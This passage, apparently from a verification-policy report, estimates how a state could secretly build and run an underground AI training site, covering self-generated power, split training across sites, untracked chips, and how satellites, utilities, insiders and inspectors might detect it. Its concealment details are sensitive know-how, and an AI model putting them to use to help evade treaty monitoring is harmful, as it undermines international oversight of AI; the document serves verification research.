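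The estimate does not account for cloudy weeks, so a real site would need more panels or backup engines. It would also need special equipment to handle short circuits. Engines and turbines briefly deliver five to ten times their normal current into a short circuit, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and this surge trips the breakers. Batteries and solar panels deliver only 1.2 to 2 times their normal current, which may not be enough to trip them.

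### What self-powered companies have changed

Thomas counts 59 American data centers that plan to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW. Companies announced 92 percent of that capacity in 2025 or later. Only four of the projects, with about 2 GW, were operating by mid-2026, and xAI owned three-quarters of that capacity. Holbrook and colleagues are much more optimistic about the trend. They count 75 GW of firm equipment orders, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026, though their company, SemiAnalysis, sells this data.

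This demand has made turbines scarcer. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025. Data center operators make up about a fifth of its gas customers. Buyers now sell their places in the queue, and Holbrook and colleagues cite a turbine slot that sold for 16 percent above its original price, or 46 percent with all costs included.

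The boom may help a late buyer of engines. Twenty-two manufacturers have now won large off-grid data center orders, up from 12 a year earlier, and they are adding capacity quickly. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, expects to increase its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030. The example site's 250 MW would be 7 percent of INNIO's 2025 output and about 0.3 percent of the firm orders that Holbrook and colleagues count. A state with its own engine industry wouldn't have to wait for foreign suppliers.

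The boom also makes off-grid power plants less suspicious. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a state can defeat the monitoring of electricity records at any scale by generating its own power, and that policies encouraging companies to do the same may make this look normal. *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Army opened nine bases to data centers whose builders must generate their own power. A large computing hall with a private power plant would once have been unusual on a guarded military site.

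But outside analysts have learned from the same projects what to look for. Epoch AI now uses gas turbine permits as one clue to a site's size, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Thomas could count 18 of the 32 engines planned for one Ohio site from satellite images. Many companies also generate their own power only until they can connect to the grid, as xAI did at Colossus 1. A plant that never connects and has no known customer would still stand out, at least if it were above ground.

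### Extra cost, delay and size

Gas engines would be the obvious choice for most states. A $500 million plant would use about $38 million of gas a year at American prices and perhaps $16 million for staff and maintenance. An open site would pay about $88 million a year for electricity, so the hidden site would save $34 million a year once its plant was running. Overall, the hidden site would cost about $465 million more than the open one after one year, or 12 percent of the open site's price, and $330 million more after five years, or 9 percent.

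The extra cost would range from about $190 million (5 percent), with the cheapest engines and five years of use, to about $800 million (21 percent), with the most expensive small turbines, an underground engine hall and only one year of use. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because some of this equipment would replace the backup generators that an open site buys anyway.

Engines take 12 to 24 months to arrive, but they needn't delay the project much if the state orders them at the start, because the digging would also take a year or two. Small turbines could delay it by up to a year, and a reactor by three to ten years.

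These are rough judgments about how far each option could stretch:

| Option | Where it stops being practical for a hidden site | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gas engines or turbines | Several hundred MW | Heat and the size of the pipeline |
| Diesel engines | About 150 MW, if the site runs continuously | 30 tankers a day |
| Reactors | About 300 MW, or any size for a state under full IAEA inspection | Years of construction, and the inspections |
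| Hydropower | Depends on the river | New dams are easy to see |
| Solar with batteries | About 10 MW | Nearly 1 km² of panels |

Gas engines can generate enough electricity for a large AI site. Holbrook and colleagues report that OpenAI is about to start a 1.4 GW off-grid campus in Texas with more than 500 engines. A site that could match GPT-6 Astra's training run in 100 days would need about 500 MW. Its plant would burn about 2,200 tonnes of gas a day and release 1,250 MW of heat.

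Inferior chips would greatly reduce this margin. With Huawei's Ascend chips, the example site would need about 315 MW, so its engines would cost $750 million to $1 billion and its fuel use would more than double. If it ran on diesel, it would need more than 60 tankers of fuel a day.

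## How much training is lost by running small, split up or hard to repair?

Most of the difficulties described so far grow with the size of the site, so a state might prefer ten hidden sites of 15 MW, each with 10,000 H100-equivalents, to one of 150 MW. Each would need a tenth of the cooling water and three tankers of diesel a day instead of thirty. Small sites are also harder to find, and losing one would leave the state with nine-tenths of its chips. A crew digging at one face could excavate each site in about ten months, roughly the time the large site would take with eight faces, and 43 trucks a day would leave each entrance instead of 345.

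But ten sites need ten entrances, and if each had a 700 m access tunnel like the one assumed earlier, the state would dig 800,000 m³ of rock instead of 300,000 m³. That would cost another $320 million to $450 million, or 8 to 12 percent of the price of the open site, though shallow sites or old mines would avoid much of this cost. The ten sites would also have to train one model together from a distance, and the evidence on how well that works is mixed.

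### Sharing one model between sites

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and compute the gradient, a list of changes to the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters. The simplest way to divide this work among sites is synchronous data-parallel training, which gives each site a full copy of the model and a share of the batch. The sites then average their gradients and make the same change to every copy before any site starts the next step.

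The weakness of splitting a run across sites is the traffic between them. Suppose the 100-day run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP trains a model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens (fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word). With 100 million tokens in each batch, the run takes 500,000 steps of about 17 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, each site has to send 16 terabits to its neighbor in every step. For the exchange to add no more than 5 percent to the training time, the link has to carry about 19 terabits a second.

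That is far more than an ordinary internet connection can carry, but a dedicated fiber can carry it easily. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger system, with 23 sites drawing 10 GW in total, joined by 4,800 km of cable carrying 6,000 terabits a second. That design would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days and add less than 1 percent to construction costs. Each pair of fibers in it carries about 51 terabits a second, so one pair would be enough for the ten small sites. Burying 1,000 km of cable at Epoch AI's price of $53,000 per kilometer would cost $53 million.

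Companies already split training between sites. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested split training on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centers 1,000 km apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* adds that Google used several data centers for its first Gemini model, though it is unclear how far apart they were.

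### Synchronizing less often

The other approach is to let the sites train alone for longer. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known version in 2023, DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the copies drift apart. The sites then average the changes each copy has made since the last shared version and apply the result to the shared model as one large step. Synchronizing every 100 steps instead of after every one cuts the traffic a hundredfold. The drawback is that between exchanges, each copy improves without the benefit of the training at other sites.

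Later versions spread the traffic out. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one piece at every step while the chips keep working. A central program merges whatever has arrived without waiting for slow or broken sites. For the trillion-parameter example, each site would have to send about 40 gigabits a second and receive as much, roughly 500 times less than with synchronous training. Compressing the updates from 16 bits to 4, which the team found harmless on a small model, would cut this to 10 gigabits a second.

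Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with ordinary synchronization over the same links. Models trained with the method averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training.

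Volunteers and start-ups have trained larger models over the public internet. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), their biggest runs by December 2025 trained models with 8 to 40 billion parameters and used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, at least 1,600 times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. In 2026 Lidin and colleagues followed with Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. The network behind that model was sustaining about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in late 2025. One of the ten hidden sites would sustain four times as much, so the gap between these projects and the frontier reflects how few chips volunteers can gather more than it reflects the limits of the method. A state that already has 100,000 H100-equivalents doesn't have that shortage.

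### How much worse the model gets

Epoch AI infers from a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues that a training run split across eight sites with DiLoCo needs 1.5 times as much computing as a run at one site to reach the same quality, which is equivalent to losing a third of the computing. If the requirement keeps growing 1.5 times with each eightfold increase in sites, ten sites would need about 1.6 times as much computing as one site, and 10,000 would need six times as much.

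The Google team's 2026 results are much better. With eight groups of chips, its models matched conventionally trained ones at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. The team also found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, which would help a state training a very large model.

There are reasons to be cautious about that result. The benchmark scores are noisy, so they could easily hide a difference as large as 1.5 times the computing would make. When the team gave its 5-billion-parameter models identical further training, the conventional model scored 21.4 percent on a knowledge test and the DiLoCo model 18.6 percent, but the DiLoCo model scored higher on a mathematics test, 35.4 percent to 23.8. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), Acker, Becker and colleagues say that most studies compare only how well models predict text and rarely test them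 on tasks after fine-tuning. Their own DiLoCo models did worse than conventional ones. Applying the result to a trillion-parameter model also means extrapolating from 9 billion parameters, a factor of more than 100.

Slow links make it harder to keep chips busy without making the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight workers joined by links of 100 to 200 megabits a second. When the workers synchronized every 100 steps, the chips were busy 36 to 53 percent of the time. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps raised that to 85 to 92 percent, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 28.2. A state with its own telephone network could avoid links that slow, unless it worried that the traffic would attract attention.

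### Ten sites of 15 MW against one of 150 MW

The table compares the two layouts, each with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The last row adds the pauses from INTELLECT-1, a run that trained a 10-billion-parameter model over the internet. Its machines worked for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronized for 7 minutes.

| Layout | Useful training in 100 days | Time to match the single site |
|---|---|---|
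| One site | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 days |
| Ten sites, synchronizing every step over dedicated fiber | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 105 days |
| Ten sites, synchronizing rarely, if Google's 2026 results hold at this scale | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 100 days |
| Ten sites, synchronizing rarely, with the 2025 penalty | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 157 days |
| The same, with INTELLECT-1's pauses | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 186 days |

Splitting the site loses between none and almost half of its training. A state that can get dedicated fiber has little reason to accept the larger losses, and 5 to 10 percent seems a fair estimate for it, including some allowance for the extra engineering. A state limited to ordinary connections would probably lose between 10 and 35 percent.

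The "useful" figures describe how good the model would be. The chips still perform every operation, so the ten sites together would cross a limit on total FLOP about as soon as one site would. Each site could also train its own model. Since 10,000 chips can exceed the limits in the stricter bans within about a month, splitting up its chips would not make it harder for a state to break those bans.

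Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 linked sites with 5,000 H100s each, and warn that even modest progress in distributed training would force inspectors to monitor much smaller clusters.

### What interruptions cost

Large clusters break down constantly. The most detailed public record is still Meta's, from the training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Teague and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. That works out to one interruption per chip every 5.8 years, which sounds reliable until the chips have to work together:

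> time between interruptions = time between interruptions per chip ÷ number of chips

At Meta's rate, a site with 100,000 H100s would have an interruption every 30 minutes. Newer hardware and software may be more or less reliable. Google's team tested its method at a much higher assumed rate of one interruption per chip per year.

If the whole run stops at each interruption, the loss depends on how quickly it restarts. If an experienced crew loses 5 minutes per interruption, the single site would waste 14 percent of its time. A hidden site with fewer specialists might lose 15 minutes and waste 33 percent. The 35 percent utilization assumed for the example site already allows for ordinary interruptions, so only the extra downtime counts as a concealment penalty. It would reduce the training done by about 22 percent.

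Splitting the site up helps, provided the sites don't wait for one another. Each group of 10,000 chips would be interrupted only every five hours, and a 15-minute restart would waste less than 5 percent of its time. In Google's simulation of 150,000 chips, with one interruption per chip per year, a single cluster spends 72 percent of its time on useful work, or 88 percent if it can continue without the broken part. Eight independent groups spend 98 percent. Google ran the method on only about a thousand real chips and simulated the failures of the rest, but the arithmetic behind the result is simple. For a badly staffed program, the time saved could make up for much of the quality lost by using DiLoCo.

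Letting groups of chips train without waiting for one another would also help a state that collected whatever chips it could find, because its faster chips wouldn't be held up by slower ones. The Google team mixed two generations of its own chips, which made some groups much slower than others. The eight groups did useful work 84 percent of the time when they waited for one another and 100 percent when they didn't, and the resulting models were about equally good.

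### What poor access and scarce spares cost

Software can restart a run, but many of the faults that interrupt runs need a person to fix them. Teague and colleagues list loose or dirty optical connectors, chips that lose their connection inside the server, and memory errors.

The best-known attempt to run servers without repairs is Microsoft's Project Natick, which left 864 servers on the seabed for two years. Fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, perhaps because the capsule held dry nitrogen and nobody could knock a cable loose. But Natick had no AI chips, and failed servers stayed off until Microsoft raised the capsule. Teague and colleagues doubt that the sealed atmosphere would reduce optical faults.

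If half of the interruptions at Meta's rate leave a fault that someone has to reach and fix by hand, the 100,000-chip site would have about 24 such faults a day. H100s usually sit eight to a server, and one bad chip often takes all eight out of the run.

| Conditions at the site | Average computing lost over 100 days | Average computing lost over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians with spare parts, repairing within a few days | Under 1% | Under 1% |
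| Technicians without spares, who move working chips between servers | 1% | 4% |
| No access at all | 9% | 28% |

Waiting a few days for a repair hardly matters, because only a few hundred chips are out of action at any time. A technician can also make up for most of the missing spares by taking good parts from dead servers. Losses are large only when nobody can get in to make repairs. The table assumes that the rest of the cluster keeps running without the broken servers and that every chip fails at the same rate. Hot or dirty halls would increase the losses.

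Spares are affordable but awkward to get. Replacing every faulty chip would take about 8,600 H100s a year, costing roughly $165 million at the server prices used earlier. If an agreement tracked new chips from the factory, the state would have to set the spares aside before tracking began, and it couldn't send broken boards back to the manufacturer. Dividing the stock among ten sites would waste some of it, because one site may run out while another has plenty. Each site would also need its own trained crew for only two or three faults a day.

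### Which forbidden work suffers least

Pre-training, the long first run that builds a model from raw text, is the work that suits a single large cluster best. Much of the rest of AI development splits easily:

| Work | Traffic between sites | Loss when ten small sites replace one large site |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, synchronizing every step | About 19 terabits a second | Up to 5% |
| Pre-training, synchronizing rarely | 10 to 40 gigabits a second | 0 to 36% |
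| Reinforcement learning | Around 30 gigabits a second | Small |
| Other post-training | None, if one site can do it alone | None |
| Experiments | None | None, except for the largest |
| Running copies of a model | None | None |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which a group of chips at any site can make on its own. Each site needs updated copies of the model but sends back only text. Sending a trillion parameters every ten minutes takes about 27 gigabits a second, and attempts remain useful even when made with a copy that is two to five updates old. According to Epoch AI, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way on more than 800 scattered machines. The machines making the attempts did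 four times as much computing as the ones updating the model.

Post-training needs much less computing than pre-training. A 10,000-chip site would reach Scher and colleagues' post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 8 hours, and a 100-chip site would reach it in 33 days. Reinforcement learning would take longer, because chips have to wait for data from memory when they generate text. A state that had stolen or downloaded a strong model could therefore do a lot of forbidden work on it without a large site.

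Experiments are mostly separate small runs, so ten sites can share them. Running a finished model is easier still to split up. A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 25 H100s, and each group of 25 can run a copy independently. A site of 1,000 H100s could run 40 copies.

Epoch AI expects the current move toward reinforcement learning and machine-generated training data to favor scattered sites, but warns that a new method needing heavy communication would give large clusters the advantage again.

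Verification proposals have mostly focused on larger operations than this. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on work that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users, though they also want inspectors to look for large scattered collections of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, and lowering the permitted cluster size if that fails. A memory limit would hinder training a model more than running one. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, have 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to run a trillion-parameter model compressed to 8 bits per parameter but far too little to train one in the usual way. Pluralis Research, another start-up, has already trained an 8-billion-parameter model by dividing its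 layers among machines so that none held the whole model, but nobody seems to have done this with close to a trillion parameters.

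## How large could one hidden site be before it is found?

Ten hidden sites of 15 MW are safer than one of 150 MW only if small sites are harder to find, which they probably are. Data centers that nobody is trying to hide seem to become much harder to find below about 10 MW. Researchers know much less about how hard it is to find larger sites that their builders are hiding.

Three things can limit the size of a hidden site: detection by other states, the supply of unrecorded chips, and the builders' ability to remove heat, supply power and dig out rock. The lowest of these limits determines how large the site can be, and each rests on different evidence.

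### Finding data centers that nobody is hiding

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it detected every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller sites, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The sample is too small to settle much. It had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Finding every large site in the sample is also weak evidence if there were few of them. If there were 20, the program could still miss up to 14 percent of large sites, and if there were 50, up to 6 percent (both at 95 percent confidence). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis, that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than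 public researchers.

They attribute the threshold to cooling equipment. A 10 MW site needs a building of only about 2,000 m² but usually has tall cooling towers on the ground beside it. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so towers beside such a small building look odd. A 1 MW site can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter container and needs only packaged air conditioning, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings have.

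The drop below 10 MW may be gentler than this suggests. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings have a central chiller, so chillers don't seem much more common than cooling towers on small buildings. Analysts willing to check that 3 percent might find many 1 MW sites, but they would have to check a lot of buildings, most of them hotels.

Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than knowing where to look for one. Epoch AI told 404 Media that some American data centers are so obscure that no news report, rumor or database mentions them, and that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. An intelligence agency has far more images and staff than Epoch AI, but it would have to search a whole country for a site whose owner, unlike the owners of those American data centers, is trying to hide it.

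Electricity records have the same weakness. A utility would notice a new 10 MW customer but couldn't tell from the load alone that it was training AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW. Many factories, hospitals and universities also draw a large, steady load, as do at least 137 American cryptocurrency mines, which average 75 MW each.

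### When the builders are hiding the site

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its data centers, other states can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At a PUE of 1.5, such sites would draw 15 to 150 MW, so the example site is at the top of the range. Koopmanschap and Barten say a site of that size would be difficult to hide, but also that they haven't investigated active concealment enough. Their range reflects how little is known and doesn't measure how large a site a state could hide.

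An underground site cooled by a river and powered by its own engines would lack the cooling towers and power lines that analysts usually look for. Other detection methods could only partly make up for this. Ground instruments can pick up the vibration of pumps and fans, but only from close by, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Scher and Thiergart add that such methods may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction. Intercepting communications also helps little, because the chips in a training run exchange their data inside the building.

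In the best analysis of a deliberately hidden site, Teague and colleagues concluded that a seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could potentially escape detection completely once it was running. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 Hz, but a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to detect the hum, usually inside the hiding country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound.

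Other states would be much more likely to find the underwater site during construction or repair than while it was running. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the kind of power cables it would need. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state is less likely to choose the seabed than a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, which construction crews and delivery trucks can reach without attracting much attention. They think a mine or building may be easier to detect once it is running, but that easier construction probably makes up for this.

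If a site's power use determines whether it is found, a hidden site can also hold more computing each year as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that runs 10,000 H100-equivalents today could run about 40,000 in three years and 100,000 in five. Real sites have improved more slowly. Colossus 1 uses 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 uses 0.85. That is one year's improvement at the estimated rate, but their chips are about two years apart. To benefit from these gains, a cheating state would also need the newest chips, which an agreement would track most closely.

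### How many chips could be missing

To fill a large hidden site, a state needs many chips that other states have lost track of. Koopmanschap and Barten use the number of such chips to estimate the largest possible hidden cluster. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

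A million H100-equivalents would need 1,500 MW, ten times the power of the example site. So even if the estimate is right, it doesn't rule out anything a state would realistically try to build. There are also several reasons to doubt it.

The step from 4.5 million to one million is a guess. It is also unclear whether the million refers to chips or H100-equivalents. A million newer chips such as Nvidia's GB200 would be about 2.4 million H100-equivalents.

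Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips to particular data centers. If a government orders a company to hand over 100,000 chips and keep quiet, a record that the company owns them doesn't help find them. The estimate is most useful against a state that has to get its chips from companies abroad, and least useful against the United States, where most of the known owners are.

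Data on smuggling can help test the estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's computing power. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, a little under half of the median, and the rest is inferred. Records of who bought a chip can therefore be wrong for hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. Some of the smuggled chips may be among the 15.7 million that Epoch AI traced, listed under their first buyer's name.

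A million missing chips would not all be in one place. Smuggled chips probably belong to many companies that bought them for ordinary business. A government that wanted to use them in secret would have to collect them from owners who would notice, and some of those owners have foreign customers and staff.

China's total number of AI chips is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and tries to settle it by counting every chip China could have obtained. If the total is uncertain by several hundred thousand chips, other states can't detect 100,000 undeclared ones by subtracting the declared chips from the total.

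The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, is more optimistic about detection. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, proposes slowing AI development so that superintelligence arrives in about 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan depends on the United States and China locating each other's chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because the largest data centers are too big to hide and sales records would reveal chips held elsewhere.

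The number of chips in the missing 1.5 percent depends on the size of a country's stock. If China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies, it could hide 30,000, enough for a 45 MW site. If the United States has 72 percent of a world stock of 15 million, it could hide about 160,000, enough for a 240 MW site. To keep a hidden site below 100,000 H100-equivalents, tracking would have to find about 95 percent of the chips in China and about 99 percent of those in the United States.

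The number of hidden chips should fall over time as chips fail. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement successfully tracks new chips from the factory, inspectors only need to find the ones that existed when it began.

### Why some researchers expect hidden sites to be found

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, are among the more confident that a large hidden site would be found. They argue that large data centers stand out in satellite images, and that the power lines feeding them should be as visible as those feeding aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which can be seen even in public images. If a site's power use looked suspicious, inspectors could visit it. They also expect states to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence, because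 it reveals less about their collection methods.

These arguments are much weaker for an underground site that generates its own power, though a gas pipeline or a new road might still reveal it. Inspectors could visit such a site only if something else made them suspicious.

Baker and colleagues rely more on people. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use technology built into AI chips or attached to them, and the other three use whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that any of the six could verify an agreement by itself if fully implemented, and they list satellite images only as a less robust supplement. But the technical methods mostly check chips that inspectors can reach, so finding a hidden site would depend heavily on the other three. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of each of those three unclear, because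 it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

A simple formula shows how much the number of accomplices matters. If each person who knows about the site has the same small chance of revealing it in any year, then:

> chance that nobody reveals it = (1 − chance per person per year)^(people × years)

| People who know | Chance of secrecy for 3 years if 1 in 10,000 talks each year | Chance of secrecy for 3 years if 1 in 1,000 talks each year |
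|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 74% |
| 500 | 86% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 41% | Under 0.1% |

Nobody knows the true rate at which insiders talk, and it must vary a lot between countries. The formula also assumes that insiders decide independently whether to talk and that someone believes them when they do. Most of the workers who dig a cavern don't need to know what it is for, so there could be far fewer insiders than workers. Still, the table shows why confident and doubtful researchers can look at the same facts and disagree. If the rate is ten times higher, a site with 500 insiders goes from a fairly safe secret to one that will probably come out.

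Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, mostly consider what sensors can detect, and sensors have trouble finding a hidden site. They agree that whistleblowers and spies could help but don't estimate how much. So the disagreement is mostly about human sources, on which nuclear history offers better evidence than the AI literature does.

### How hidden nuclear sites came to light

Three secret nuclear sites in the Middle East give some idea of how long a state can keep a major project hidden. The dates are those usually given in official accounts and histories.

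| Site | Construction began | Exposed | Time | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran (uranium enrichment) | About 2000 | August 2002 | About 2 years | An Iranian opposition group announced it, and satellite images and inspectors confirmed it |
| Fordow, Iran (uranium enrichment) | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | 2 to 3 years | Western intelligence agencies tracked it, and Iran declared it days before they announced it |
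| Al Kibar, Syria (reactor) | About 2001 | 2007 | About 6 years | Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building |

These dates are when the sites were publicly exposed, and intelligence agencies sometimes knew earlier. American officials said in 2009 that they had been watching Fordow for several years.

Satellites photographed all three sites, but the images were most useful when someone already had a reason to look. Natanz was the easiest to see, because Iran dug an open pit for its underground halls and covered them afterwards. Those halls have at least 50,000 m² of floor, more than the example site would need. Fordow is inside a mountain, so satellites could see only the tunnel entrances and the work going on outside. American analysts had noticed the building at Al Kibar but couldn't tell what it was for. Syria had enclosed the reactor in a plain, box-shaped building and planned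 to cool it with water piped from the Euphrates.

Al Kibar is the most worrying case for anyone trying to find a hidden data center. The reactor would have produced about 25 MW of heat, a sixth as much as the example site, but it never operated, so there was no heat to detect. Only photographs from inside the building convinced Israel that it was a reactor.

The record is also biased, because it includes only the sites that others found. Iraq ran a large uranium-enrichment program in the 1980s that inspectors and Western agencies mostly missed until a defector described it after the 1991 Gulf War. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. International inspectors had left only 19 months earlier, and no government had publicly reported the hall. North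 Korea had installed the centrifuges in an existing building, and a state might convert a factory or a mine for AI computing in the same way.

Data centers differ from nuclear sites in ways that make them both easier and harder to find:

- **Power and heat.** Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, which would use perhaps a megawatt. The example site would use 150 times as much, and it would need fuel, cooling and a way to release the heat for as long as it ran.
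- **Physical traces.** Enrichment leaves tiny particles of uranium that inspectors can collect on a cloth years later. A data center leaves nothing like that, and its racks, transformers and pumps are the same as those in thousands of legal sites.
- **Purchases.** Agencies have watched the trade in centrifuge parts for decades. AI chips are ordinary commercial goods that companies buy by the million, and Epoch AI's estimate suggests that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of them past American export controls.
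- **Who is watching.** Iran and Syria were among the countries that American and Israeli intelligence watched most closely. A larger country, or one that nobody suspected, might keep a site hidden for longer. An agreement on AI would also have to create an inspectorate, whereas the IAEA was more than 40 years old when Natanz came to light.

The data center would probably be easier to detect than a nuclear site while it was running, but harder to detect while its builders were buying the equipment. Two to six years seems a reasonable guess for how long a closely watched country could hide a large underground site, with a real chance that nobody would ever find it. Digging would take nearly two years, but a site that stayed hidden for six would have time for many training runs.

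### Limits in megawatts

The earlier figures for heat and digging also imply limits on a site's size in megawatts. A river can hide about 0.84 MW for every cubic meter per second of flow, if the heat mixes completely. One pair of air tunnels can remove 15 to 30 MW. Eight crews working through a single access tunnel could dig enough space for 270 to 540 MW in two years.

For a large country with a big river, sound rock and its own engine factories, the physical limits on a site's size are in the hundreds of megawatts, so discovery is the main constraint. A site of about 15 MW would have a good chance of staying hidden for years, because it needs few staff and little fuel. A 150 MW site is possible, but it would run a serious risk of exposure before or soon after it opened. A 500 MW site, which could match GPT-6 Astra's training run in 100 days, would also be close to the limits for digging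 and gas engines. A small country would probably run out of chips before it reached these limits.

The table assumes H100-class chips and a PUE of 1.5. The limits based on chip counts also assume that all the missing chips are at one site.

| Method | Assumption | Limit for one site |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | An ordinary building that nobody is hiding | About 10 MW |
| News, permits and public databases | American sites that nobody is hiding | Some sites under 100 MW go unnoticed |
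| All detection methods | Active concealment, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | Somewhere between 15 and 150 MW |
| Heat and sound from the seabed | A site already running in deep or fast-moving water | 150 to 200 MW could go unnoticed |
| Chip count | 1 million chips missing worldwide | 1,500 MW |
| Chip count | The median estimate of chips smuggled into China | 1,000 MW |
| Chip count | 98.5 percent of American chips tracked | 240 MW |
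| Chip count | 98.5 percent of Chinese chips tracked | 45 MW |
| Heat | Air through one pair of tunnels | 15 to 30 MW |
| Heat | A river carrying 180 m³ a second | 150 MW |
| Heat | A river carrying 3,000 m³ a second | 2,500 MW |
| Power | Diesel engines | About 150 MW |
| Power | Gas engines with a pipeline | Several hundred MW |
| Digging | Two years through one access tunnel | 270 to 540 MW |

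## Does building in secret take too long to matter?

An underground version of the example site would probably take about two and a half years to build, roughly a year longer than an open one. If other countries kept enlarging their training runs in the meantime, the site would be far behind them when it opened. If an agreement had stopped everyone else, the state would lose very little ground by taking the extra year, and the main harm would be another year in which somebody might find the site.

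### A schedule for the example site

Crews can dig while factories build the engines, so the two waits overlap. The table shows when each step would start and finish, in months after the state decides to build.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveying the rock and designing the site | 0–3 | 0–6 | 0–9 |
| Digging | 3–14 | 6–21 | 9–33 |
| Waiting for the engines | 3–15 | 6–24 | 9–33 |
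| Installing the equipment | 14–18 | 21–29 | 33–45 |
| Testing | 18–19 | 29–31 | 45–48 |
| Hidden site running | 19 months | 31 months | 48 months |
| Open site running | 13 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Delay caused by hiding | 6 months | 13 months | 18 months |

The digging times are those given earlier for 300,000 m³ with eight working faces (fast) or four (middle), and for 600,000 m³ with four (slow). The engines take 12, 18 or 24 months to arrive. Installation takes four months in the fast case, as it did when xAI installed 100,000 chips in an existing factory, and 12 months in the slow case, which is how long Lefdal's customers usually wait. The times for surveying, testing and installation in the middle case are guesses.

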